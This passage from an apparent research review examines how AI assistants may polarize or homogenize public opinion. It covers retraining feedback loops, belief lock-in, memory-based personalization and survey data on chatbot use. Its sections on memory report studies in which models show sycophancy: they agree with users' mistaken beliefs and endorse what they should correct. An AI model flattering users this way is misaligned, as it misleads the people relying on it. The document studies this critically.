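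Wu and colleagues ran the model on two real social networks, one of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant and one of 2,163 members of the Slovak site Pokec whose profiles described their attitude to smoking. They compared perfect prediction with three cruder methods that observed 80% of the people and predicted the rest. On the Yelp network, when predictions had full weight, the variance of opinions fell almost to zero within 50 rounds of retraining under all four methods. The networks and starting opinions were real, but the changes in opinion followed the model's rules. Nobody has measured how much of a person's starting point comes from a platform, and it is probably far below the researchers' default average of 0.9.

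### When retraining settles

Both calculations belong to the study of performative prediction, which examines predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) mention self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples in *Performative Prediction*. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data it helped produce yields the same model. Earlier theorems guaranteed that retraining would reach a stable model, but only if the model's influence was weak. Two papers from 2026 extend the guarantee to strong influence.

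Hardt (2026) assumes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. For example, the time people spend watching a video may depend 10% on its quality and 90% on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the platform's prediction. Each round of retraining then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about 90% of the initial error is gone after 22 rounds, and the prediction eventually reflects quality alone. In the opinion model, people's initial opinions correspond to quality, which is why the average returned to its initial value after the first version's lean.

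If a change in the prediction causes a larger change in the outcome, plain retraining makes the error grow. Hardt proves that retraining still converges if it penalizes large predictions or rescales them after each round. It then recovers the ranking of the alternatives, but not the size of the gaps between them. This remedy is unnecessary in the opinion model as long as k is below 1 and people are at least slightly stubborn, because feedback is then always weaker than the change that caused it.

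When a model's forecasts change people's opinions, retraining it on only the latest opinions may never produce a stable forecast. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example, restated here as a forecast of public support for a proposal. If the forecast is above 50%, everybody opposes the proposal, and otherwise everybody supports it. A forecast of 0% produces full support, so the retrained model forecasts 100%, which produces full opposition, and the cycle repeats forever. If the developer instead trains each version on all the data so far, the first six forecasts are 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50% and 60%, and the swings gradually die out.

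Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result without assuming anything about how people respond to predictions. If the training method does about as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data, then a random mixture of its successive versions is stable, meaning that no other model would have predicted the data from that mixture better on average.

A model can be stable in this sense while public opinion remains unstable. In the example, the forecasts settle near 50%, yet the whole public still switches sides with every version. Stability is also possible when opinions are uniform or false. If everyone holds the same false belief, a model that repeats it predicts their opinions perfectly, and retraining doesn't change the model.

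### Evidence counted twice

The opinion models above average people's views and leave out how sure people are. Lock-in, a state in which a belief has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it, depends on exactly this. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group that consists of one AI model and many users who are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, the following happens:

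1. Every user makes a new measurement, which contains random error.
2. The AI model combines the users' current beliefs, discounting the confidence of each by a trust weight p.
3. Every user combines the AI model's belief with her own measurements, discounting its confidence by a trust weight q.

(Qiu and colleagues write λ₁ and λ₂ for p and q.) The users do not talk to one another. The users and the AI model all update by Bayes' rule, and their updates would be correct if the beliefs reported to them were independent of their own. But the AI model's belief already reflects each user's earlier belief, and the users' beliefs reflect what the AI model told them, so both sides count the same evidence more than once.

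Suppose there are 100 users and both trust weights are 0.2. A single measurement by Ann adds one unit of confidence. The AI model gains 0.2 units from it, and each of the 100 users then gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 units from the model. Together the users have gained four more units, all from the same measurement. The next pass around the loop turns these into 16, and after ten passes there are about a million. Later measurements still add only one unit each, so they can no longer change anyone's mind.

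If both trust weights are 0.05, the first pass adds a quarter of a unit and the second a sixteenth. Ann's measurement counts 1.33 times in total, which does little harm. In general, each pass multiplies the confidence by (N − 1)pq, where N is the number of agents including the AI model. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this product is at most 1, and are certain to lock in to a false value if it is greater. With 101 agents, lock-in is certain if both trust weights exceed 0.1.

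In numerical simulations run to check the result, the group's estimate approached the truth when the product was 0.9. At exactly 1, the estimate still approached the truth, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, all 15 runs converged on false values.

A "false" value here is any value other than the exact truth, even one very close to it. In the example with trust weights of 0.2, the first few rounds determine the outcome, but they contain measurements by 100 people whose errors largely cancel out. We calculate that the final estimate typically misses the truth by less than a tenth of one person's usual error. The miss would be larger if everyone began with the same misconception, because averaging cannot remove a shared error. Lock-in does more damage when the true value changes. If it changes after the twentieth round, the group will stay at the old value and be extremely confident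 in it.

### How much people discount, and how trust changes with numbers

The theorem assumes that nobody corrects for recycled evidence. If users and developers recognized and ignored some of it, each pass would multiply confidence by less. In the example, they would have to ignore more than three quarters of the recycled evidence to bring the multiplier from 4 to below 1. Qiu and colleagues doubt that people make this correction, arguing that developers treat human feedback as if the model had not influenced it and that users see chatbots as objective third parties. They also mention forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and knowledge that a model acquires independently of its users.

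The number of users, N, matters even more. If trust did not depend on N, lock-in would be inevitable for any popular assistant. With a billion users and q = 0.1, the AI model would have to give each user a weight below one hundred-millionth to avoid lock-in. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust usually falls as a group grows, since a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a private discussion with 5 friends.

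Suppose the AI model divides a fixed total weight P equally among its users. Each user's weight is then P/(N − 1), and the condition for lock-in becomes

Pq > 1

The number of users no longer appears. If the AI model gives its users' combined opinions as much weight as its own (P = 1), lock-in requires q above 1, meaning users trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. Some people may do so on tax law or medicine, but probably few do on abortion.

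Ordinary training is closer to this second case. In Hardt's idealized account of language-model training, a model learns to reproduce the mixture of statements in its data. If 70% of the relevant texts support a policy, the model's answers support it 70% of the time. Training on ten times as many texts in the same proportions would leave those answers unchanged, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model it would make the language model ten times as confident.

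Later stages of training can still turn a majority into near-unanimity, as they apparently did in Parikh's word test. An assistant that did the same with opinions would present a 70% majority as the only view, and the next round of training data would contain a larger majority. Runaway confidence therefore seems more likely to come from this effect than from the number of users.

### A simulated authority and a year of real chats

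Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with initial beliefs about a question from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. The same model played an authority, which read their beliefs and broadcast a summary. The simulated people thought the authority was an expert, although its only information came from them. They then revised their beliefs according to how much they had been told to trust it.

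On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the 0-to-1 scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. One question was whether people will remember the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she did not step down. Opinions on it began in two clusters that averaged about 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were close to 0.9. Opinions also converged near an extreme in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

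The formal model does not predict this outcome. Its agents average their measurements, so a group that began with an average of 0.5 should have become very confident in a value near 0.5. Something else must have pushed opinions to the extreme. The authority may have exaggerated the majority view when it summarized the group. Or GPT-4.1 Nano may have had its own opinion about Ginsburg, toward which 101 copies of it drifted. The second explanation would not require a feedback loop. Repeating the simulation with an authority that never reads the group's beliefs could distinguish between the two explanations.

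Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year, on a website that offered access to the models. They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations, such as a moral principle or a political cause, and arranged them in a tree with similar concepts close together. Their main measure of diversity is how far apart two concepts from users' messages typically lie in this tree, from 0 when all concepts are identical to 1 when they are unrelated. They concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

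Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. When the analysis included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences, such as a change in who uses the site, act gradually and should not suddenly change the trend on that day. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could test, and each downturn was significant. On other measures, the result for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo version was ambiguous.

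A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the date, their language and several other factors. New versions appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

These findings are a weak test of the loop. Qiu and colleagues call them early-stage evidence and acknowledge that they do not know why diversity fell and have not ruled out every confounder. A new version of a model can change what people ask about because it is better at some tasks or because people respond to its different style of answer, even if the developer did not train it on users' opinions.

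The measure also captures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. If everyone discusses the same election and half of them support each candidate, their concepts are very similar while their opinions are as polarized as possible. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments, run either by chatbot companies or through a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To test the whole loop, an experimenter would also have to retrain the model on what the participants wrote.

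### Model collapse and the limits of human data

Researchers have a separate worry, which they call model collapse. A model trained on text from an earlier model can lose some of the variety in the original human text, and its successors can lose more. Suppose 5% of texts express an unusual view and a developer samples 50 texts to train the next model. The sample has an 8% chance of containing no example of that view. If it has none, the next model never expresses the view, and neither does any later model trained only on that model's output.

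Human text limits this process. Hardt considers a model retrained in rounds, each time on a mixture of fresh human text and text from its predecessor. In the idealized case without sampling errors, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human text by the share of model-written text. Even if that share is 90%, only about a tenth of the initial distance remains after 22 rounds. The distance still approaches zero if the share of human text shrinks over time, provided it does not shrink too fast.

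The model approaches the target much more slowly if developers keep all the old text. Reducing its distance from the target to a tenth takes on the order of 100 rounds if half of each new batch is human writing, and on the order of 10 billion if only a tenth is. This matters less if the developer's first collection is human writing, because the model then starts close to the target.

This reply works for model collapse because it assumes that the model does not affect what people write. The retraining loop for opinions arises when it does. Even if a developer removed every AI-written sentence from the training data, fresh human text could still carry the previous version's influence, because people may have changed their opinions after talking to it. The loop can also shift a population's average opinion without reducing variety, so a test for model collapse would not detect it.

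Text written before assistants were widespread would help more. In the example with a stubbornness of 0.05, biased data shifted the average by 1.9δ. If half the weight in setting the neutral point came from a representative record of people's initial opinions, the shift would be 0.49δ. But the old text would keep pulling people toward those opinions even when they had good reasons to change their minds. To avoid this, a developer would need current opinions from people the assistant had not influenced, who become harder to find as more people use it or talk to someone who does.

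## Personal assistants that learn from each user

An assistant can also adapt to each user without retraining, by remembering what they have told it. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues' *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep notes on users' preferences and past conversations, and such systems usually add the notes to the instructions for each new chat. Memory therefore gives each person an assistant that reflects their own earlier opinions, rather than the same new model that everyone gets from retraining on pooled conversations.

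### A running average of one person's values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has such an assistant. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, describe a person's values by her position on 60 scales from −1 to 1, but one scale is enough to follow the argument. The assistant keeps a record m of the user's values x and updates it at every step:

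m(t+1) = (1 − ℓ) m(t) + ℓ x(t)

The learning rate ℓ determines how quickly the record adjusts when her values change. (Tomašev and colleagues call it λ.) If ℓ is 0.1 and her values jump from 0 to 1, the record reaches 0.1 after one step and about 0.65 after ten.

Several influences act on the user's values at each step:

- The assistant pulls her toward its record of her with strength α.
- Circumstances pull her toward the values that currently suit them, with strength w. An ageing population, for example, may call for different attitudes to work and retirement.
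- Friends pull her toward their average with strength f.
- Small random changes represent her own exploration.

Each pull equals its strength times the distance to the position it pulls toward. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the equations it is the assistant's influence on the user. The assistant holds the user back only because it keeps treating her as if she still held her earlier views, not because it argues for any position.

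### Falling behind a changing world

Suppose the values that suit the circumstances move in one direction by v per step, and the user's friends hold the same values as she does. After a while, she and the record both move at speed v. The record moves by ℓ times its distance from her, so that distance must be v/ℓ. Her own speed is the pull of circumstances minus the pull of the record:

v = w × lag − α × v/ℓ

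Solving for her lag behind the circumstances gives

lag = (α + ℓ) / (ℓw) × v

The second column of the table applies this formula to the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, ℓ = 0.1 and w = 0.05). The other columns follow from the same equations.

| Assistant's influence α | Lag behind steady change | Typical lag behind random drift | Steps for half of a remaining gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|
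| 0 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.015 | 89 |

An assistant with an influence of 0.5 therefore makes the lag six times as large, or 12% of the whole scale. Faster learning reduces the lag, from 0.24 to 0.08 if ℓ is also 0.5. But the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18 if the assistant also supplies half of what the user learns about her circumstances and slants it toward its record of her.

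The formula applies to steady change. Tomašev and colleagues present its result as a lower bound for less regular change, which is right if random movements are added to a trend. But the smooth drift in their simulations has no trend, and steps in random directions largely cancel out. The third column shows that without a trend, the lag is much smaller and grows less with α.

Talking to friends does not reduce the average lag if everyone faces the same circumstances, because the friends lag too. But if only some people use assistants, they can drift away from everyone else. With steady change and an influence of 0.5, users and non-users who never talked to each other would end up 0.2 apart, even though no assistant had exaggerated anyone's values.

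### Recovering from a sudden change

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes, such as a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis might cause. They moved the best-suited values by 0.8 in a random direction for 1,000 users and counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. In the model, well-being depends on how closely both the user's values and the assistant's record fit the circumstances, because the assistant does some tasks for her.

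Recovery took longer when the assistants had more influence, and it slowed sharply when α was above 0.25 and ℓ was below 0.1. In a separate run with a shock of 1.5, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but the paper describes one with α at 0.5 as trapped.

The paper also proves that the effects of any single shock eventually die out, so "trapped" is too strong a word. By the model's equations, when the run ended 120 steps after the shock, about 6% of the gap would remain if α is 0.1, and about 37% if it is 0.5. In the lock-in through pooled data described earlier, by contrast, new evidence no longer has any effect.

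When people adapt slowly, circumstances can also change more slowly, because institutions respond to what people value. Suppose institutions move toward the population's average values at the same rate as people adapt to circumstances. Compared with the speed at which they would change if institutions did not respond to values, circumstances then change half as fast without assistants, a third as fast when α is 0.1, and a seventh as fast when α is 0.5.

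The paper proposes assistants that reduce their influence and learn faster when a user's values fall behind changing circumstances. This requires knowing which values suit the new circumstances, and a developer may know this no better than the user does. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every change in circumstances as one that people's values should follow. Assistants that held people to their earlier values could protect against harmful changes, such as an erosion of respect for human rights.

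### An outdated record that the user does not notice

People might be expected to stop using an assistant that no longer understands them. In the model, the probability that a user relies on hers is

exp(−5 × (1 − s) × d²)

where d is the distance between her values and the record. The sycophancy index s, from 0 to just under 1, represents how well the assistant hides that distance by seeming to agree with her. If the record is 0.5 away from her values, she relies on the assistant 29% of the time when s is 0 and 78% of the time when s is 0.8.

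Under steady change, the assistant hardly needs to hide anything, because the distance between the user and the record is v/ℓ for any value of α, or only 0.02 with the default settings. The user relies on the assistant more than 99% of the time, even when both are far behind the circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The index changes how often the user delegates tasks to an outdated assistant, but not how far her values move, because α does not depend on how much she uses the assistant. If using it less reduced its influence, a user who noticed that its record of her was outdated would escape that influence. Sycophancy would then slow changes in her values by keeping her from noticing.

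### Why personalization alone preserves disagreement

If circumstances stop changing, the assistant's record of the user comes to match her current values. Its answer then differs by one unit for every one-unit difference in her values, which means its response slope k is 1. The assistant exerts no pull on her because there is no longer any distance between her values and the record.

Whether subcultures survive then depends only on friends and circumstances. Suppose two groups live in circumstances that favour −1 and 1. With a neighbour similarity of μ, they settle at a distance from the middle of

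w / (w + f(1 − μ))

This is the Friedkin–Johnsen result from earlier, with circumstances replacing initial opinions and a stubbornness of w/(w + f). If μ is 0.6, the groups settle at −0.71 and 0.71 when f equals w, at −0.2 and 0.2 when f is ten times w, and almost at 0 when it is a hundred times w. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in any connected network, everyone approaches the average of what the different circumstances favour as f/w grows. Social influence erases subcultures when the groups are in contact and it is much stronger than the pull of their own circumstances.

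Assistants that have caught up with their users do not affect this outcome, because their pull is added to the others and has shrunk to zero. If using assistants led people to talk to their friends less, f would fall and more of the difference would survive. But every pull is toward a point within the range of the starting values and the values that circumstances favour, so only random exploration can move anyone outside that range. Polarization beyond the initial spread therefore requires exaggeration as well as personalization.

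An assistant whose record lags behind its user's opinion can temporarily seem to exaggerate that opinion. In the earlier example of two camps at −2 and 2, suppose each person's assistant supplies a fifth of outside influence and learns at a rate of 0.1. After two steps, the right-hand camp has moved to 1.40 but the record is still at 1.96, so the slope is temporarily 1.4. The lag delays convergence, but the camp still ends up at 1.15, exactly where an echo of its current opinions would have left it.

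Developers also give assistants values of their own. In an extension of the model, the record moves toward the developer's values with strength g as well as toward the user. The response slope is then

k = ℓ / (ℓ + g)

and the neutral point is the developer's position. If ℓ is 0.1 and g is 0.05, k is 0.67. With α at 0.1 and w at 0.05, a developer in the middle would bring the two groups from −1 and 1 to −0.6 and 0.6 even if they never talked to each other. Personal assistants that learn from one another's output have a similar effect. Their records converge even if their users have no contact, which also lowers the slope.

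Memory could raise the slope above 1 if it reduces a user to a label. Fu and colleagues point out that a model given only a user's political identity must infer the user's opinion from a stereotype. Suppose two camps average −2 and 2, but the assistant places them at −5 and 5 and repeats those positions to their members. The slope between the camps is then 2.5. Within each camp it is 0, because everyone with the same label gets the same answer, and members at 8 would hear a milder version of their own view. Stereotyping would therefore make each camp more uniform while pushing the two apart.

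### How memory changes real assistants' answers

In most tests, memory increases sycophancy, but by very different amounts. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users and counted how often the models endorsed something they should have corrected or qualified. They repeated the test with different material placed before the messages.

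| Material before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.5 |

The profile increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile made little difference. The long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, so length alone did not cause the increase.

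An assistant that stores short extracts from past chats can adopt a user's mistakes more often than one that rereads the chats in full. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in one chat, then tested how often the model switched from a correct answer to the mistaken one in the next. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier chat. With three commercial memory systems, which store short extracts, the rate was 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 4%.

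The extracts often kept the user's belief but dropped the assistant's objections to it. With Mem0, the system with the highest rate, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticized the user in the earlier chat. But it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. In terms of the model, the record seems to update quickly when a user explicitly changes their mind.

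People usually change their minds without announcing it, which makes the change harder for an assistant to detect. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for cases in which a new fact implicitly invalidates an old memory, such as when someone who cycles to work mentions an injury. *AlpsBench* (2026) reports that current models have difficulty with preferences that drift. This suggests that ℓ may be low for gradual changes, but nobody has estimated ℓ or α for a real assistant.

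Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions that the user's stored beliefs should not have influenced, and found a median failure rate of 97%. They had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the rate shows how models handle hard cases and not how often the problem arises. Memories also affected answers on unrelated subjects, with a median failure rate of 53% on another 200 questions chosen in a similar way.

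*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and a chatbot. The researchers condensed each student's chats into a profile and asked five models about personal conflicts in which the person asking was in the wrong. Profiles made three of the models more likely to find no fault with the user, by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. They had no significant effect on GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

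The results on politics were weaker. The students rated how closely explanations of policy matched their own views, and giving the model access to their past chats did not significantly increase the match overall. The match increased only to the extent that the model could infer a student's politics. A very accurate inference raised it by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, compared with no inference. By the students' own ratings, GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of them at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

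*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* examines how ChatGPT stores users' political opinions and how its answers differ once it has them. The researchers repeated simple opinions to ChatGPT up to ten times, and it stored none of them. After they discussed abortion with it at length, it saved a note that the user "strongly supports abortion rights". On questions about other subjects, accounts with conservative memories received more answers that mentioned the economy and local matters, while accounts with liberal memories received more that mentioned democracy and global matters.

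Even if an assistant has no memory of a user, the user's wording can reveal their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models changed their stance in response to politically loaded terms and premises, as well as to a declared ideology.

None of these studies measured a response slope. An assistant that agrees with its users more often has a higher k, but it may still only repeat what they think. The effect on political answers also seems small in ordinary use. In the test with real ChatGPT accounts described earlier, memory moved answers about the election only slightly toward the user's party.

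### Comparison with recommender systems

Social media feeds already learn from each user, so they offer a precedent. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, simulated 500 people watching short videos on one political topic. The system recommends videos based on what each person has liked, how long they watched, and what is popular with everyone. Each video pulls the viewer's opinion toward its stance, and people watch longer when a video is on their side and takes a strong position.

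The outcome depended on how many different stances the videos offered, from one extreme to the other:

| Stances on offer | Effect on opinions | Comparable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2, both extreme | People move to the two extremes | k above 1 |
| 3 to 9 | One stance goes viral and most people gather around it | k near 0 |
| 11 or more | Little change, since everyone finds videos close to their own view | k near 1 |

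A chatbot can write an answer to fit any opinion, so it most resembles a video feed with many stances. Variety did not always prevent polarization. With 21 stances and a system that strongly favoured whatever had already worked for a user, the average distance from the mean opinion grew by about a third in an initially moderate population, while already divided populations became slightly less divided. Giving more weight to overall popularity brought opinions together, because the videos that went viral were usually close to neutral.

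The size of these effects depends on a strong assumption that people are easily influenced. With the paper's main settings, a single extreme video moves someone's opinion from 0.2 to about 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. When Davidson and Ye made people much more attached to their initial opinions, they found similar patterns but much smaller effects.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender system in which users also have friends and creators adapt their content to their audiences. Opinions in the model cluster more when recommended content has more influence. A recommender that also takes into account the user's friends and those friends' contacts produces fewer clusters, but its suggestions match each user's opinion less closely. A personal assistant could do something similar only if it knew what the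 user's friends thought, which would raise privacy problems.

Evidence from real platforms supports only some of the assumptions behind filter bubbles, in which personalization shields people from other views. Davidson and Ye cite a study of TikTok in which watching as little as a quarter of a video significantly changed later recommendations, so feeds respond to slight signs of interest. They also cite a test on a large Chinese video platform, where a recommender designed to satisfy users' taste for variety improved the company's results. Narrowing what people see is therefore not always the most profitable choice. Both findings concern what people watch, and a feed can become narrower without changing anyone's opinion.

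## The measurements that would decide between polarization and homogenization

Whether assistants leave a population more divided or more alike depends on at least nine quantities, and researchers have good figures for only a few of them. The table gives the best current estimate of each. The last column shows the effect of a higher value in the Friedkin–Johnsen model with assistants, if k is below 1 and everything else stays the same.

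| Quantity | Best current estimate | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Use share (a) | Unmeasured; probably a few percent for politics | Strengthens the assistant's effect in either direction |
| What assistant use displaces | Unmeasured | More disagreement if assistants replace conversation with opponents, less if they replace partisan news |
| Response slope (k) | Roughly 0.2 to 0.7, from one audit | More disagreement |
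| Neutral point (ν) | Left of centre for four leading models | Moves the average to the right; the gap between camps stays the same |
| Stubbornness (λ) | Varies by person and subject; 0.3 is only illustrative | More disagreement, but less influence for assistants |
| Neighbour similarity (μ) | At most about 0.6 for typical Facebook users | More disagreement, but assistants are less likely to add to it |
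| Persistence of belief change | Often 36–60% after three or four weeks; about 15% after ten months | Larger effects in either direction |
| Sorting between assistants | Little by party | More disagreement if the assistants lean opposite ways |
| Weight of user data in retraining | Not public | The neutral point follows users' opinions, and the average can drift if the data are biased |

### How many people ask assistants about politics

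Surveys cannot measure the use share directly, because people don't know what fraction of the influence on them comes from a chatbot. People can say what they use chatbots for, and Pew Research Center asked Americans about this several times in 2026. The table draws on Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026), Eddy's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026), and Van Green.

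| Activity | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots at all | About half | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots every day | About a quarter | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | Haner |
| Use chatbots for emotional support | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Used chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |
| See AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% | Eddy |

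The share who get news from chatbots rose from 9% in 2025, but 65% of adults never do and only 1% prefer chatbots to other sources. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of those who used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, which is about 3% of all adults.

These figures allow a rough guess at the use share for politics. If the 15% who get news from chatbots got a tenth of their outside influence from chatbots, and nobody else got any, the average use share would be 1.5%. If they got half, it would be 7.5%. The 20% in many of the earlier examples therefore fits heavy users, or a possible future, better than the whole population today.

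Conversation records also suggest a low figure. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. At ten conversations a week, a typical user would discuss immigration about once every eight months and abortion about once every five years.

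Most political conversations with AI assistants are practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included official forms and public benefits. Users asked for information or help with documents far more often than they stated an opinion. An assistant can mirror a user's opinion only if the user reveals it, though it may guess their politics from other clues. The datasets contain conversations that people agreed to release or chose to share, so they may not represent private use.

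People seek advice on other subjects much more often than on politics. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use asked for advice or information. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* puts the share concerning relationships or personal reflection at only 1.9%. A use share measured for politics would therefore be a poor guide to opinions on health or money.

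Averages also hide differences between people. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents across the countries surveyed used chatbots for news each week, compared with 16% of those on the far left and 15% of those on the far right. The institute attributes this partly to greater interest in news at both ends. Velez and colleagues expect political conversations with chatbots to come mainly from people who follow politics closely, whose opinions are usually the hardest to shift. The use share may therefore be highest among people who are hard to persuade.

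AI summaries in search results reach many more people than political conversations with chatbots do. A summary usually responds to a few words typed into a search box, so it has less information about the user's views to mirror than a chatbot that has talked with the user for months. If summaries have a lower response slope, most of the AI-written answers people read could be pulling them toward a common view, even if chatbots are sycophantic. Counting chatbot users alone therefore can't settle whether AI is polarizing or homogenizing public opinion.

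### What people would have consulted instead

The effect of an assistant depends on what it replaces. When it replaces conversation, disagreement rises if the assistant's slope, k, is above the neighbour similarity, μ. The same comparison applies to any other source it replaces. Suppose readers choose a newspaper for its politics, and its articles are 0.9 times as far from the middle as the readers are. An assistant with a slope of 0.7 agrees with these readers less than the newspaper does, so replacing the newspaper with it reduces disagreement.

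Surveys suggest that chatbots have more news use than conversation to replace. In a 2025 Pew survey on where Americans first turn for breaking news, reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% named a preferred news organization, 28% search engines, 19% social media, 5% people they know and 1% chatbots. If chatbots took users from the other four sources in proportion to their size, about 6% of those users would come from conversation.

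But breaking news may be a poor guide to how people form opinions. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they ask follow-up questions, which was the most common use. A friend might otherwise have answered some of those questions. Zu suggests that chatbots take on requests that would have gone to search engines, government websites, human helpers or nobody. When a request would have gone to nobody, the assistant adds a source without displacing another. The person may then give the assistant weight that she would otherwise have given her initial opinion, which makes an increase in disagreement less likely.

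Researchers could use diaries to measure which other sources people use less when they have an assistant. They would ask people each day what they did about a political question that came up, and randomly give some of them free access to an assistant. The diaries would have to record whether each conversation was with someone who disagreed, since people can stop having those conversations without spending less time socializing.

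### The same assistant with opposite effects

Take the two camps that start at −2 and +2, with a stubbornness of 0.3 and a neighbour similarity of 0.6. Let 70% of each person's outside influence come from other people and 30% from news with a slope of 0.9. On average, what someone hears then lies at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 times her own distance from the middle. The gap of 4 points shrinks to

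4 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.69) = 2.32

Now add an assistant with a neutral point of 0 and a slope of 0.7, near the top of the estimated range.

| Use share | Final gap if the assistant replaces conversation | Final gap if it replaces news |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 5% | 2.34 | 2.29 |
| 25% | 2.40 | 2.17 |

The assistant's answers and all the users' characteristics are the same in both cases, but it increases disagreement in one and reduces it in the other only because it replaces a different source in each. The use share determines the size of the effect, and at 5% the gap changes by about 1% or less in either direction.

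Whether the assistant increases or reduces disagreement depends on which source it replaces only if its response slope, k, is between 0.6 and 0.9, the slopes of the two sources. If k were 0.5, the assistant would reduce disagreement whichever source it replaced, and if k were 1, it would increase disagreement either way. An error of 0.2 in k could therefore matter as much as not knowing which source the assistant replaced.

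### How long a changed belief lasts

The model assumes that people keep using assistants. If someone consults one only occasionally, the effect on her opinion depends on how much of the change from one conversation lasts until the next. Several experiments have measured how much of the change lasts after conversations in which a chatbot tried to persuade people.

The best-known result on correcting false beliefs comes from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was undiminished two months later.

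Changes in political opinions seem to fade more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with chatbots that argued for a political position. After a month, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with champion debaters and other human persuaders. The chatbots moved people by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1.9 points (about 15%) remained after a median of ten months.

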